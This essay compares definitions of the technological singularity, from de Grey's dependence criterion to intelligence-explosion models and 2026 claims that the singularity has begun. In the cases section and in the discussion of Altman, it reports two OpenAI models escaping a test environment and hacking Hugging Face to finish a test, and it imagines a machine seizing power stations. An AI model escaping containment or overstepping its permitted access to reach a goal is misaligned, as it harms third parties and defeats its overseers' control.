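De Grey gave human motivation an unusually large part in his account of progress. At the 2006 Summit he asked why nobody had flying cars and why people had not gone to Mars, and answered, "We can't be bothered, basically." National pride had taken Americans to the Moon in the 1960s, but there was no similar pride to take them to Mars in the 1980s. He thought that Kurzweil's projections relied heavily on continued public enthusiasm, and that trends such as Moore's law can end when that enthusiasm does.

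This explanation is too simple for aviation. Supersonic airliners were noisy and expensive to run, and flying cars would be dangerous, so people may have wanted faster travel but decided that it was not worth these drawbacks. The general point still holds, because past progress depended on people's willingness to pay for it, and a curve of that progress doesn't guarantee that they will keep paying.

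Success can increase motivation as well as exhaust it. The biologist David Sinclair had said that medicine could extend human life only modestly. The bioethicist Leon Kass, an opponent of radical life extension, replied that modest success in science tends to make people try for much more. In the 2004 paper, de Grey sided with Kass. He told the Summit that the first striking laboratory results would be the "acid test". Enthusiasm could then snowball, as it did for the internet, or people could take the prospect seriously for the first time and decide against it. Amor Mundi's *Aubrey de Grey, Technological Immortalism, and the Idea of a Longevity Singularity* (2008) mocks longevity campaigners for making the defeat of death sound like a matter of spending tax money in the right places. In the talk, at least, de Grey treated both the money and the enthusiasm as uncertain.

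De Grey did not expect people to lose interest in postponing ageing, since those who depend on a treatment to stay alive are unlikely to stop caring whether it works. And because the required rate of progress falls after the Methuselarity, even slow and irregular progress might be enough to keep them alive.

In the Edge answer, he predicted that the acceleration of technology as a whole will end. People will use medicine, molecular machines and superintelligent computers to deal with their present troubles, and then with irritations they have not yet noticed. Eventually every field will reach the state that aviation is in now, and people will prefer to enjoy the technology they have. Progress will continue "fitfully and at a decelerating" rate, and humanity will be completely satisfied with its condition. This is an S-curve like the one Modis described, except that its ceiling comes from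 what people want rather than from physical limits. A period of extremely fast change could still come first, so he could call that period the singularity in the loose sense.

De Grey gives little reason to think that the satisfaction will be complete. He says new irritations will "grow on us" as old burdens disappear, so they may never run out. His examples of what drives progress also include national pride and personal greed, which often depend on having more than somebody else, and two rival countries cannot both be satisfied by being ahead.

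Self-improving machines are an even bigger problem for the prediction. De Grey had told the Summit that such machines would bring about the singularity "in next to no time", and that artificial intelligence needed less public support than a Moon landing because researchers could develop it on fairly cheap computers. A machine that improves itself does not need continued public interest, so human contentment would stop its progress only if it had always done what people wanted.

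## Later attempts to sort the definitions, 2010 to 2025

By the time de Grey's essay appeared in 2009, the word "singularity" had so many meanings that some critics wanted to abandon it. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to sort them instead. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine. (A 2013 version appeared in *The Transhumanist Reader*, which Max More co-edited.)

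### Sandberg's nine meanings

| | Meaning | Advocates Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more | Gary Flake |
| C | Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
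| D | Emergence of superintelligence | The Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon: people can no longer foresee the future | Vinge |
| F | Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| G | Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rewards and instability until there is a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
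| H | Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | The Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| I | Infinite progress in a finite time | Few, if any |

The list includes Yudkowsky's three schools as A, C and E. It improves on them by separating C from D, since the Institute had said that a single superhuman mind would be a singularity even if it never improved itself. None of the nine meanings is about technology on which people depend.

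Sandberg then goes through about twenty growth models and labels most of them with these letters. In the simplest, human intelligence X stays constant while machine intelligence grows in a straight line:

Y = a + bt.

The machines overtake people when t = (X − a)/b. This is a singularity in sense D, even though nothing accelerates. It may still come as a surprise, because people are bad at noticing differences between minds much less intelligent than their own.

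The artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a model in 1985 that does nearly the reverse. C is the effective number of computer scientists, human and artificial, with the human ones counted as 1. R is yearly spending on artificial intelligence, x is computing power per dollar, and A is a constant:

C′ = Rx and (log x)′ = AC.

Money buys artificial researchers, and the more researchers there are, the faster computing gets cheaper. If C and x both start at 1, eliminating x gives

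C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

The C² term makes C infinite at a finite date. Suppose that human researchers alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, and that yearly spending at the starting price would buy as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. C then becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

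Machines in this model don't have to be more intelligent than a person, only about as good and cheap to copy, so Sandberg labels the model A, B and I, but not C or D. He complained of a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and such models are still lacking. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that recent economic models measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and so describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

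Sandberg's overview mentions dependence once, under sense F. In what Turchin called a metasystem transition, separate systems join into a larger one and "often become dependent on the larger entity", as cells did when they formed animals. By analogy, people might become parts of a global superorganism and depend on it. But the idea doesn't require this to happen quickly, and the biological transitions were slow.

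Heylighen's version adds the speed. He compares it to a model in which N is the human population and T is the productivity of technology, with constants a, b and c:

N′ = a(bT − N)N and T′ = cNT.

The largest population that technology can support is bT. If the population stays close to that limit, T′ is roughly bcT², so T would become infinite in a finite time. People in this model depend on technology to survive, because many would die if T fell far enough. This makes it the closest model in the overview to de Grey's definition, although Sandberg does not describe it that way. The model has a poor record, however, because population growth departed from the hyperbolic curve around 1970. Heylighen attributes this to people having fewer children and investing more in each.

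### Intelligence and speed

In 2010 Chalmers distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, which earlier writers had often treated as one. Suppose that human-level machines design computer chips, and that they need two years of their own working time to double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. This speed explosion needs no increase in intelligence, because the later machines would give the same answers as the first one, only sooner.

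An intelligence explosion without a speed explosion is just as easy to imagine. If each machine designed a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and each design took two calendar years, intelligence would double about every fifteen years. It would eventually pass any finite level but never become infinite.

Chalmers combines growth in speed and intelligence by supposing that each new machine is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. Speed and intelligence then both pass every finite level within four years, which he says would "truly deserve" the name singularity. This happens in a finite time only because each machine takes less time to design than the one before. Ord shows more generally that, however large the improvements are, growth has no vertical asymptote unless the time needed for each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero.

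Chalmers uses the distinction to sort the meanings of the word. In a loose sense, a singularity is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity. He adopts a sense in between, which he considers the core one, namely Good's intelligence explosion with or without a speed explosion. He argues that superintelligence will follow "soon after" machines surpass people, and he allows "soon after" to mean within decades.

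Chalmers then reconstructs the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. This version requires only a capacity G that improves the ability to create systems with more of G, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning. If G explodes, H does too. He writes that people care about the singularity because they care about specific capacities, such as doing science, making weapons or bringing about world peace, and that how each one relates to G is a separate question.

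This leaves more room for de Grey's concerns than anything else in these schemes. If H were the ability to develop the medicines and power supplies that people rely on, an explosion in H would matter for the reasons that probably interested him. But H is still a capacity of the machine, and people might not come to rely on it.

### The view from inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012), a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence, considers who would notice a singularity. He imagines a society of software minds, which he calls insiders, running on ever more powerful computers. Ordinary people watch from outside, and he calls them outsiders.

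In an "inward" explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. Outsiders can record what happens and study it in slow motion for a while, but they fall further behind. Eventually the process may look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. In an "outward" explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. Outsiders then have to compete with them for resources and will probably lose.

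The insiders may notice even less. If the extra computing power speeds up their minds and their surroundings equally, nothing changes for them except that the outside world seems to slow down. If it goes into creating more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

Hutter defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". This definition may be hard to apply to intelligence, because outsiders might have no way to confirm that it had exploded. They could still confirm a speed explosion by measuring the computing power. Hutter also overstates how little the insiders would notice, since his own analysis allows for minds that speed up relative to their surroundings. Such minds would have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions.

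Under the dependence definition, outsiders could recognize a singularity without understanding the insiders. If the insiders supplied their medicine and electricity, outsiders could tell from their own lives that something enormous had happened. Hutter discusses only the machines' dependence on people. He expects ordinary people to "play a diminishing role" in building the computers, so the machines would stop depending on them.

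### Eden's three conditions

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, described the singularity as an event or phase that would radically change human civilisation, which could cover almost any sufficiently dramatic technology. Eden narrowed the definition in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policymakers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank. In it, Eden argues that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century have acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in common. According to a footnote, the 2012 definition left out superintelligence because Eden and colleagues thought it was implied.

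Eden supports this mainly by surveying what people have written:

- For acceleration, he lists quantities that various authors expect to grow ever faster, including intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output and the flow of energy through a system.
- For discontinuity, he cites the sentence that Ulam reported from von Neumann and compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon. A small advantage in problem-solving let humans leave the other apes far behind, so he expects superintelligence to make a similar break.
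- For superintelligence, he says that every scenario includes minds so far beyond people's that IQ scores would mean nothing.

A survey can show how people use a word, but this one depends heavily on which accounts count as careful. Neither von Neumann's sentence, which Eden treats as the canonical definition, nor the opening definition in Kurzweil's 2005 book mentions superintelligence. The list of accelerating quantities is also a problem, because economic output could accelerate while intelligence did not. Accounts that all predict "acceleration" may therefore be predicting different things.

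Eden found that accounts meeting all three conditions still describe one of two very different events. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and overcome disease and ageing. He blames much of the confusion in public debate on using the same word for both events.

His conditions don't include whether anyone relies on the new technology. The closest is discontinuity, which he explains mostly as a limit on what people can foresee or understand.

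According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but plays down discontinuity. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), Chaisson says the singularity is real and approaching but unlikely to be more fundamental than many earlier steps in the history of the universe. He may well be right on that scale, but people who live through the change will judge it against their own lives, and a routine step in cosmic evolution could still end everything familiar to them.

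### Weak and strong singularities

Ihor Kendiukhov, of the economics faculty at Humboldt University in Berlin, wanted a definition that left less to judgement. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives two:

- **Weak singularity:** machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence.
- **Strong singularity:** machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time.

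Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition, in which a quantity goes to infinity, because researchers can measure intelligence in many ways and disagree about when a machine has passed people. Such a quantity passes every threshold, so anyone who uses the strong definition will not mistake a lesser event for the singularity.

The accompanying model has two stages. While people design the machines, machine intelligence A grows at a rate set by constant human intelligence I. Once A reaches I, the machines take over the design work:

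A′ = kIA, and then A′ = kA².

As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures intelligence by processor performance and assumes that it doubles every eighteen months and that human intelligence is 100 times that of the machines of the time. On these assumptions, the weak singularity arrives after about ten years and the strong one a little over two years later. If people were 1,000 times ahead, both would arrive only about five years later. The result is much more sensitive to the form of the feedback. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A rather than with A itself, the strong singularity never happens.

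The strong definition avoids false alarms, but it still requires the kind of judgement it was supposed to remove. Kendiukhov admits that no real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so somebody would have to decide how closely a real trend must follow the curve.

Whether intelligence "approaches infinity" can also depend on the choice of scale, as an example of Hutter's shows. If perfect chess scores 1 and a program's score I rises steadily to reach 1 at the end of the year, there is no explosion. But if skill is measured as 1/(1 − I), the same program's skill goes to infinity on the same day. Intelligence has no agreed scale, but the weak definition requires only a ranking of machines and people, which is less demanding, though also hard to settle.

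A strong singularity guarantees that every threshold on the same measure is crossed, but not that anyone depends on the machine, so it does not quite guarantee every other kind of singularity. Kendiukhov takes it as obvious that intelligence near infinity would transform the economy and the rest of technology. That is very likely, but it is a prediction about what the machine would do, or what people would do with it.

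### Three feedback loops

Work from the research organisation Forethought focuses more on how runaway AI progress would happen than on what to call it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. They measure the room for improvement in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better software. Their figures are very rough and do not account for human obstacles such as regulation.

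| Loop | What AI improves | Delay in the loop | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | Months | about 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months | about 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building the factories | Years | about 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

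A software explosion would use only the software loop. If that loop is too weak, adding better chip designs might still produce what Davidson and colleagues call an AI-technology explosion. If both are not enough, adding robot-built factories might produce a "full-stack" explosion. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent with software and chip technology, and about 90 per cent with all three.

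The table separates what causes acceleration from how far it can go. Chip production is the feedback loop most likely to keep accelerating, but it has the longest delays and the least room to grow on Earth. Software might not accelerate at all, though it has the most room to grow if it does. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, and the next explosion cannot start until new chips and factories are built. If the singularity is defined as an intelligence explosion, it is unclear whether this scenario contains one singularity or two.

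They set no minimum speed for an intelligence explosion, since they consider any threshold "fairly arbitrary". They would apply the term even if AI systems replaced human researchers and made progress much faster, but at a constant rate. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, similarly report a recent account in which AI brings about years of progress in months. Researchers now use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for very fast progress in one technology, which brings its meaning much closer to Kurzweil's original sense of "singularity".

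The delays determine whether capability could reach a singularity in the strict sense, becoming infinite at a finite date. Li and colleagues proved that in their models, a fixed delay in the feedback, however short, prevents this. In the version without randomness, capability grows as a double exponential instead. Davidson and colleagues expect the delays to shrink during an explosion, but in their fastest conceivable case, effective compute still doubles only about once a day. That is about a hundred times faster than recent progress, but it would not make capability infinite at a finite date. Under de Grey's definition, the time people need to come to rely on new technology is a delay of the same kind.

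The dependence that Davidson and colleagues discuss is mostly that of AI developers on everyone else. A software explosion might leave power with the few companies or countries that own the chips and the best algorithms. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries, so their owners would all have some influence. It would also expand the industries that supply people's daily needs, so it is more likely than a software explosion to count as a singularity under the dependence definition. But measuring effective compute would not show whether it met that definition, because effective compute measures the resources available to the machines rather than what people get from them.

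### The singularity as a stage of evolution

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, returns to defining the singularity in terms of technology as a whole. He describes it as a period in which major breakthroughs come extremely quickly and together transform the human condition within a timespan that matters to an individual life. Much like Kurzweil in 2005, Erden leaves intelligence out of the definition and treats AI as the likely cause. The reference to a lifespan improves on Kurzweil's "so fast" because it excludes slow changes such as the spread of farming.

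Erden argues that such a period would continue a very old trend. Evolution keeps parts that work and builds on them. Once cells had reliable internal machinery, larger organisms could reuse it in new combinations. Inventors likewise combine existing devices into new ones, which help scientists make discoveries that lead to further inventions. Progress therefore speeds up, as in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. AI would strengthen this process because it could draw on all human knowledge at once and would not have to train each new generation of experts from scratch.

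The shared mechanism makes Erden's account more than a list of shrinking gaps between milestones, but it does not establish how fast the next stage will be. Reusing old parts can produce exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth, or a long pause while nobody finds a useful combination, and Erden does not estimate the strength of the feedback.

Erden also thought that existing AI could not drive the process, because neural networks overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new and cannot reliably build on what they have learned. Erden proposed a redesign based on how organisms develop. At least in mathematics, AI seems to have advanced without it. Li and colleagues recount that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, many with computer-checkable proofs, and that three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error.

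Erden's definition refers to a transformed human condition, which is different from dependence on technology, but dependence matters to the most hopeful part of the argument. Erden expects redesigned systems to have parts that experts can understand and modify, and concludes that human control over the process will be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability". Understanding a machine helps people decide whether to stop it, but if it also runs their hospitals and power stations, they may understand it and still be unable to turn it off.

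## What each definition counts as a singularity: six cases up to December 2026

Most people who defined the singularity expected intelligence, technology and everyday life to change together, so the differences between their definitions seldom mattered to them. The differences matter when one of the three changes without the others, as happens in the table's five imaginary cases. The sixth case is AI as it stood in December 2026.

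Some authors changed their definitions, so the table uses one version of each. Good's definition requires runaway growth in machine intelligence. Vinge's 1998 definition requires superhuman intelligence and forms of progress that people find harder to understand, but not great speed. Kurzweil's, from his 2005 book, requires technology to change so fast that it permanently transforms human life. The Singularity Institute's requires only one smarter-than-human mind. The table uses the loose sense of the dependence definition because nothing real can satisfy the strict one.

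| Case | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil | Singularity Institute | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Molecular manufacturing transforms the economy without any superhuman mind | No | No | Yes, if it is fast | No | Yes, if it is fast and people rely on it |
| 2. A superintelligent machine exists but nobody relies on it | Only if it starts a runaway | Probably | Only if it transforms human life anyway | Yes | No |
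| 3. People slowly enhance their brains beyond present genius | No | Yes | No | Yes, but with no clear date | No |
| 4. A technology improves explosively but few people use it | Only if it is machine intelligence | Only if it is superhuman intelligence | Probably not | Only if it is superhuman intelligence | Not unless many people rely on it indirectly |
| 5. People depend completely on a technology that improves slowly | No | No | No | No | No |
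| 6. AI in December 2026 | Not yet | Arguably | Not yet, except perhaps in mathematics | Arguably | No good evidence |

### Molecular manufacturing and an unused superintelligence

In the first case, engineers learn to build almost anything atom by atom, and the economy changes completely, but nobody is more intelligent than before. Vinge would probably have said this could not happen, because he expected that people without better minds would never absorb the resulting "glut of technical riches". Kurzweil's 2005 definition counts the case if the change comes quickly enough, but his 2024 definition does not. If molecular manufacturing took a century to spread, none of the five definitions would count it.

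Even if molecular manufacturing made new goods cheap, it would not meet the dependence definition while the old factories were running, because people could go back to them. They would come to depend on molecular manufacturing as those factories closed and the workers who knew how to run them retired, which might happen years after the economy had changed. So the two definitions that count this case could date it differently.

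The second case is a singularity for the Institute as soon as somebody switches the machine on. Vinge would probably agree, because his main condition was superhuman intelligence, although an idle machine would not produce the strange new progress he also expected. Good's intelligence explosion requires the machine to design a better machine, so an ultraintelligent machine whose owners only let it play chess would not cause one.

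The other two definitions give different results when a machine affects people who do not rely on it. If a machine escaped and took over the power stations, human life would change quickly and irreversibly, which is enough for Kurzweil, but nobody would have relied on the machine. The dependence definition would therefore exclude the kind of disaster that the Institute most wanted to prevent. De Grey could reply that these people do depend on the machine, since it controls their electricity. But this stretches "depend" to include being under something's control without relying on it.

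A small event of this kind happened in July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the models chose Hugging Face because it might have material that would help them complete the test. The attack did not depend on whether Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's models.

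### Slow enhancement, narrow use and the power grid

Slow enhancement causes the most trouble for definitions that leave out speed. Suppose that the cleverest people in each generation are slightly cleverer than those in the last. Vinge included better human brains among his four routes and used present-day humans as his standard of comparison, so he would have to count this even if it took 300 years. The Institute would count it too, but could not say when it happened. Its standard was a mind "significantly beyond the humanly possible level", and that level would keep rising because each generation would regard its own geniuses as human.

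The fourth and fifth cases each have half of what the dependence definition requires. To see how the halves combine, give every technology a level x and a weight d, where d is 0 if nobody would miss the technology and 1 if everybody's life would collapse without it. The total amount of technology on which people depend is then

D = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …

and it grows at the rate

D′ = (d₁x₁′ + d₂x₂′ + …) + (d₁′x₁ + d₂′x₂ + …).

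The first bracket is the improvement of technologies, each weighted by how much people depend on it. The second is people's growing dependence on existing technologies. In the fourth case x′ is huge but d is close to zero, and in the fifth d is close to 1 but x′ is small, so D doesn't grow very fast at first in either case.

The definition can misclassify the fourth case later on, because if x follows a curve to infinity, d times x does too, however small d is, unless d is zero. Read literally, the definition would count a technology whose x followed such a curve even if only one village depended on it. De Grey surely did not mean this, but he did not say how many people must depend on a technology, or how heavily. Counting users doesn't settle the question either, because very few people operate the machines that print computer chips, but almost everybody relies on the chips.

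The second bracket raises a different problem, because "an increase in technology on which humans depend" could mean that people rapidly come to depend on something that is hardly improving. For example, a country might close its bank branches and move all payments to old but reliable software. Dependence would increase quickly, but that increase could never be asymptotic by itself because d cannot rise above 1. Once everybody depends completely on a technology, D can grow only if the technology improves.

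### What AI could do by the end of 2026

In late November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory known as VP versus VNP. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, adds less famous examples, such as a historian who used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes.

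*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI put online in October dealt with more than 370 open problems. This is better evidence of superhuman ability than any one proof, because no human mathematician has settled hundreds of open problems at once. Every theorem has a first proof, and being first can be a matter of luck or of a good new tool.

Good's definition still excludes these systems, because he required a machine to far surpass the best person at every intellectual activity, and they don't do so at programming. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

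The Institute's definition is harder to apply. Under the test in its FAQ, a machine must achieve goals more effectively than people can, in a wider range of environments. AI meets the first condition in mathematics, but whether it meets the second depends on how one counts environments. Someone who counts mathematics as one narrow field will say the singularity has not happened, while someone who counts its hundreds of branches separately might say it has.

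Vinge's definition comes closest to fitting. A person and a model worked together on the Riemann proof, and one of his four routes to a singularity was a connection between user and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. In 1993 he did not think a person with a good workstation qualified, even with full marks on an intelligence test. The proof is a stronger case, because some people get very high marks on such tests unaided, and nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years of trying.

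His second condition, progress that people find harder to understand, also has some support. Kahn writes that mathematicians will need months, perhaps years, to work through OpenAI's proofs. When a computer has checked a proof, people can know that a theorem is true well before any of them knows why. They may still understand all the proofs eventually, so the difficulty could come from the volume of material rather than the difference in kind that Vinge had in mind.

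### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Good's explosion also requires machines to improve machines at a steady or increasing pace. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this in an interview published on 29 November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress.

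Both can be true. Google's report also found that AI was automating some components of research while people remained involved, and speeding up one component has a limited effect on the whole. If a component takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − p + p/s).

The News International reported that the share of code changes with roughly 75 per cent AI involvement rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. This rise is less dramatic than it looks, because writing code may not be what slows researchers down. If programming takes a fifth of the time that goes into a new model, and AI makes it three times faster, the whole process is only 15 per cent faster. Even if programming took no time, the process would be only 25 per cent faster.

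Kavukcuoglu's remark is also weaker than it sounds. AI could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, if the remaining problems are harder and researchers need the extra help to keep up their old pace. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with both faster releases and better quality, but did not claim that the loop runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their number is weak evidence of how fast the best model is improving.

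The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to revise their expectations in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range. The lower figure would be hard to distinguish from Google's finding, and the higher would be a large change in the pace of AI development.

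Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before they updated their forecasts, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would nearly satisfy Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. These forecasts rely heavily on an estimate for one company, and that estimate has a wide range of error.

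A runaway requires the multiplier on the rate of progress to keep rising, so a single doubling is also not enough. If Anthropic's progress stayed at twice its old rate, its doubling times would halve and then stay constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a method that assumes something like this rising multiplier for programming. They estimate how long u − 1 takes to double, where u is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and extend that trend.

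Suppose that the speed of all AI research followed the same rule, starting at u = 1.7, with u − 1 doubling every six months. Research would be 3.8 times as fast as it used to be after one year, 12 times after two and 46 times after three. Capability would grow as a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model, and would be finite on every date. Three years of this would probably count as a singularity for anyone who uses the word loosely, but it would not meet the strict dependence definition.

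### People who say the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to announcing the singularity in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main argument is that the singularity will feel ordinary to the people in it. He says that wonders become routine and people soon expect more. The image of an event horizon fits this argument, because someone who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon.

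Altman's "event horizon" does not fit Yudkowsky's sense of the term, a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted, because Altman goes on to make predictions. He expected systems that can work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and the mathematics of that autumn proved him right, so the future after his horizon was foreseeable at least a year ahead.

Altman calls the use of AI in AI research only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", although his word "takeoff" suggests an intelligence explosion. Like Kurzweil, he describes progress as a smooth exponential, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Such a curve has no particular point at which a takeoff could start. But Altman doesn't expect the break in human life that Kurzweil's definition requires. He thinks that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, since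 people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

In July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News explained the singularity as the point where the technology can improve itself. On the same day, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explained it as AI that surpasses humans. The two reports therefore attribute different claims to Altman, and the remark they quote is compatible with either.

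Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity had not arrived because the models were pursuing a task people had set. He said AI would also have to choose its own goals and sustain itself. None of the five definitions requires this. Good hoped for a "docile" machine but still thought it would start an intelligence explosion. Jackson is describing a loss of human control, which is a different event, though it may be the more important one to watch for.

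The payments company Stripe (2026) was more precise about its evidence. In an August letter to investors, it said it had "decided" that the singularity began on 1 January, because it saw a large inflection in long-run trends such as the rate at which people start new firms. This definition is based on pace and is close to Kurzweil's of 2005. It also has a little of Vinge's unpredictability, since the letter adds that the world is becoming harder to predict. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded from the letter that Stripe probably won't sell shares to the public soon, because it thinks a private company can cope better with such a period.

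Kahn obtained some of the figures. The number of companies incorporating through Stripe's Atlas service more than doubled, sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, and the median new customer in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median new customer in 2025 had at the same stage. These are big changes, but Stripe's customers are not typical of the economy, and Stripe says that innovative firms are more likely to choose it. An inflection also only means that a trend has changed. To show runaway growth, Stripe would need several years of data in which each doubling took less time than the last.

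The number of new firms is an odd measure of technology, because it could rise if a tool made paperwork easier without greatly changing what firms can make or how their customers live. Stripe's evidence supports a claim that business changed quickly in 2026, but it does not establish that human life has changed irreversibly, which Kurzweil's definition also requires.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Kahn reports that Clark quoted Vinge as defining it as the moment when AI speeds up scientific discovery so much that people struggle to keep up. Mathematics in late 2026 fits that description well. Bauschard opens by describing machines that start improving themselves and set off an intelligence explosion, but his evidence is about ability. It consists mostly of difficult things that AI did in a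 single week. Since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not improve Claude, this evidence supports the Institute's definition better than it supports his opening description.

### What it would take to measure dependence

Nobody in this group bases the claim on dependence, although Altman's essay comes close. He wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people "rely on" ChatGPT every day for increasingly important tasks, and that a small flaw in it could do great harm because so many people use it. But the number of daily users doesn't measure dependence. Someone may consult a chatbot every day and lose very little when it is down, while a person who never uses AI may still depend on it because a pharmacy manages its stock with it.

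Rapid growth in the use of AI does not by itself show that people depend on it. Stripe's letter announced that it was buying OpenRouter, a company that passes software developers' requests to whichever AI model they choose. The number of tokens, or small chunks of text, that OpenRouter handles had been growing by 9 per cent a week, a rate that would multiply it nearly ninetyfold in a year. Some of this growth may be business that OpenRouter won from other suppliers, and the figures do not separate uses that people depend on, such as keeping a factory running, from those they could easily do without, such as writing a birthday poem.

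The most suggestive evidence comes from one-person firms. Kahn cites an analysis by the Nasdaq Economic Institute which found that their number rose by 20 per cent after 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes this to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, which let an owner handle work that would otherwise need employees. If the institute is right, many of these owners depend on AI in de Grey's sense, because without it they would have to hire somebody, do less, or close.

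ABC News notes another kind of reliance, in which the stock market and the economy increasingly depend on massive AI spending for growth. This is dependence on investment, and it would exist even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

To apply the dependence definition, researchers would have to estimate d, the harm that people would suffer without a technology. They could observe what stops when the technology fails, but the result would depend heavily on how long the failure lasts. A hospital with a generator can manage for some hours without mains electricity, and a software company can manage for a day without AI by doing other work, such as holding meetings. After a month the loss might be much greater, or it might be smaller because people had found other ways of working. But people who haven't practised those other ways for several years may no longer remember them. A useful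 study would therefore record the losses after a day, a month and a year, and repeat the measurements as AI improved.

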